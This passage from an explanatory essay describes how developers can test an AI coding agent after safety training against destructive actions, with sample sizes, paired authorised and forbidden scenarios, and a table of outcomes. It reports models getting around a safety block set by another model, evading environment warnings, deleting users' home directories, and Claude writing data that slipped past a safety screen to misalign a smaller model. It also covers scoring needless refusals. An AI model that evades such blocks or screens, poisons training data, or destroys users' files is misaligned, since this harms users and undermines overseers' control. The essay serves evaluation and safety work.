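Better screening may not remove the risk. Dixit cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which a model's traits passed to other models through training data, even after the researchers paraphrased the whole dataset. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's model Claude to write data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. After enough practice against the screen, Claude succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play. A red team that writes database disasters isn't trying to evade a screen, so its data should be less dangerous. Still, a clean screening result can't replace testing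 the trained agent.

### Checking the trained agent

As a first test, the developer restores the prefix of each of the 600 held-out security negatives and lets the agent choose its next action, both before and after training. One attempt at each prefix is too few. If the agent made the catastrophic choice once in 1,000 attempts before training, it would fail only 0.6 times on average in 600 attempts. With fifty attempts at each prefix, or 30,000 in total, it would fail about 30 times. If the trained agent then never fails in 30,000 attempts, its failure rate at those prefixes is probably below about one in 10,000. Running this many attempts is practical because each requires only one decision, but the test doesn't measure how often the agent reaches such prefixes.

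The developer also needs scenarios written after training has finished, so that nobody can have shaped the training data around them. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra. In one test, a second model had just blocked a command as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In another, the obstacle was a warning from the environment, such as an access error, and the stakes were mostly low. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, so Astra's perfect score in the first test of restraint didn't guarantee one in a similar test.

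Real incidents are a good source of new scenarios. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Most often, the agent had full access to the computer without a sandbox. It tried to change `$HOME`, the variable that points to the user's home directory, to point to a temporary directory, and mistakenly deleted the user's real home directory. Training an agent to respect a user's edits, or to use the right database, might not prevent this. A test could give the agent a task that needs a temporary directory and check which files remain after it cleans up.

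To check that the agent still carries out authorised deletions, the developer runs each scenario twice from the same prefix, once with a request that permits the destructive call and once with a request that doesn't. A single safety score wouldn't show whether training changed the agent's completion of authorised tasks or its forbidden side effects. In *AGENTBOUNDARY*, Yang and colleagues score the two separately, so the staging reset has four possible outcomes: the agent completes it or doesn't, with or without forbidden side effects.

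| Authorised work done | Forbidden harm | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Reset staging only |
| Yes | Yes | Reset staging and production |
| No | Yes | Wiped production and left staging alone |
| No | No | Stopped or asked |

If the agent stopped, the run counts as a needless refusal only if the staging password worked. If there are many needless refusals, the developer should add more authorised pairs.

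These tests should run with and without the safety instructions the agent will have in deployment. In OpenAI's workplace tests, Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases without its confirmation policy and in none with it. Testing only with the policy would have hidden a weakness that training had left in the model.

Tests on ordinary tasks need to include tools the agent did not see in training. In Kovalenko and Redchych's experiment, every version trained with negatives completed at least 99% of the familiar office tasks when it could combine several calls in one turn. Compared with training on good examples alone, success was 3 to 4 percentage points lower on harder office tasks, which included new kinds of request and irrelevant tools, and 12 to 21 points lower in the shop. For a coding agent, the developer could use a database client, a hosting service and a repository that are absent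 from the training data, and record how often the agent finishes and how often it interrupts the user.

Finally, the agent may have learned bad behaviour unrelated to deletion. The scores of Dixit's models on general safety benchmarks all fell by similar amounts, so those benchmarks couldn't show which model would leak five times as often as before. The developer should include some scenarios where the agent could leak a confidential file. About 120 runs before training and 120 after would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the leak rate from 4.6% to 15.5%.
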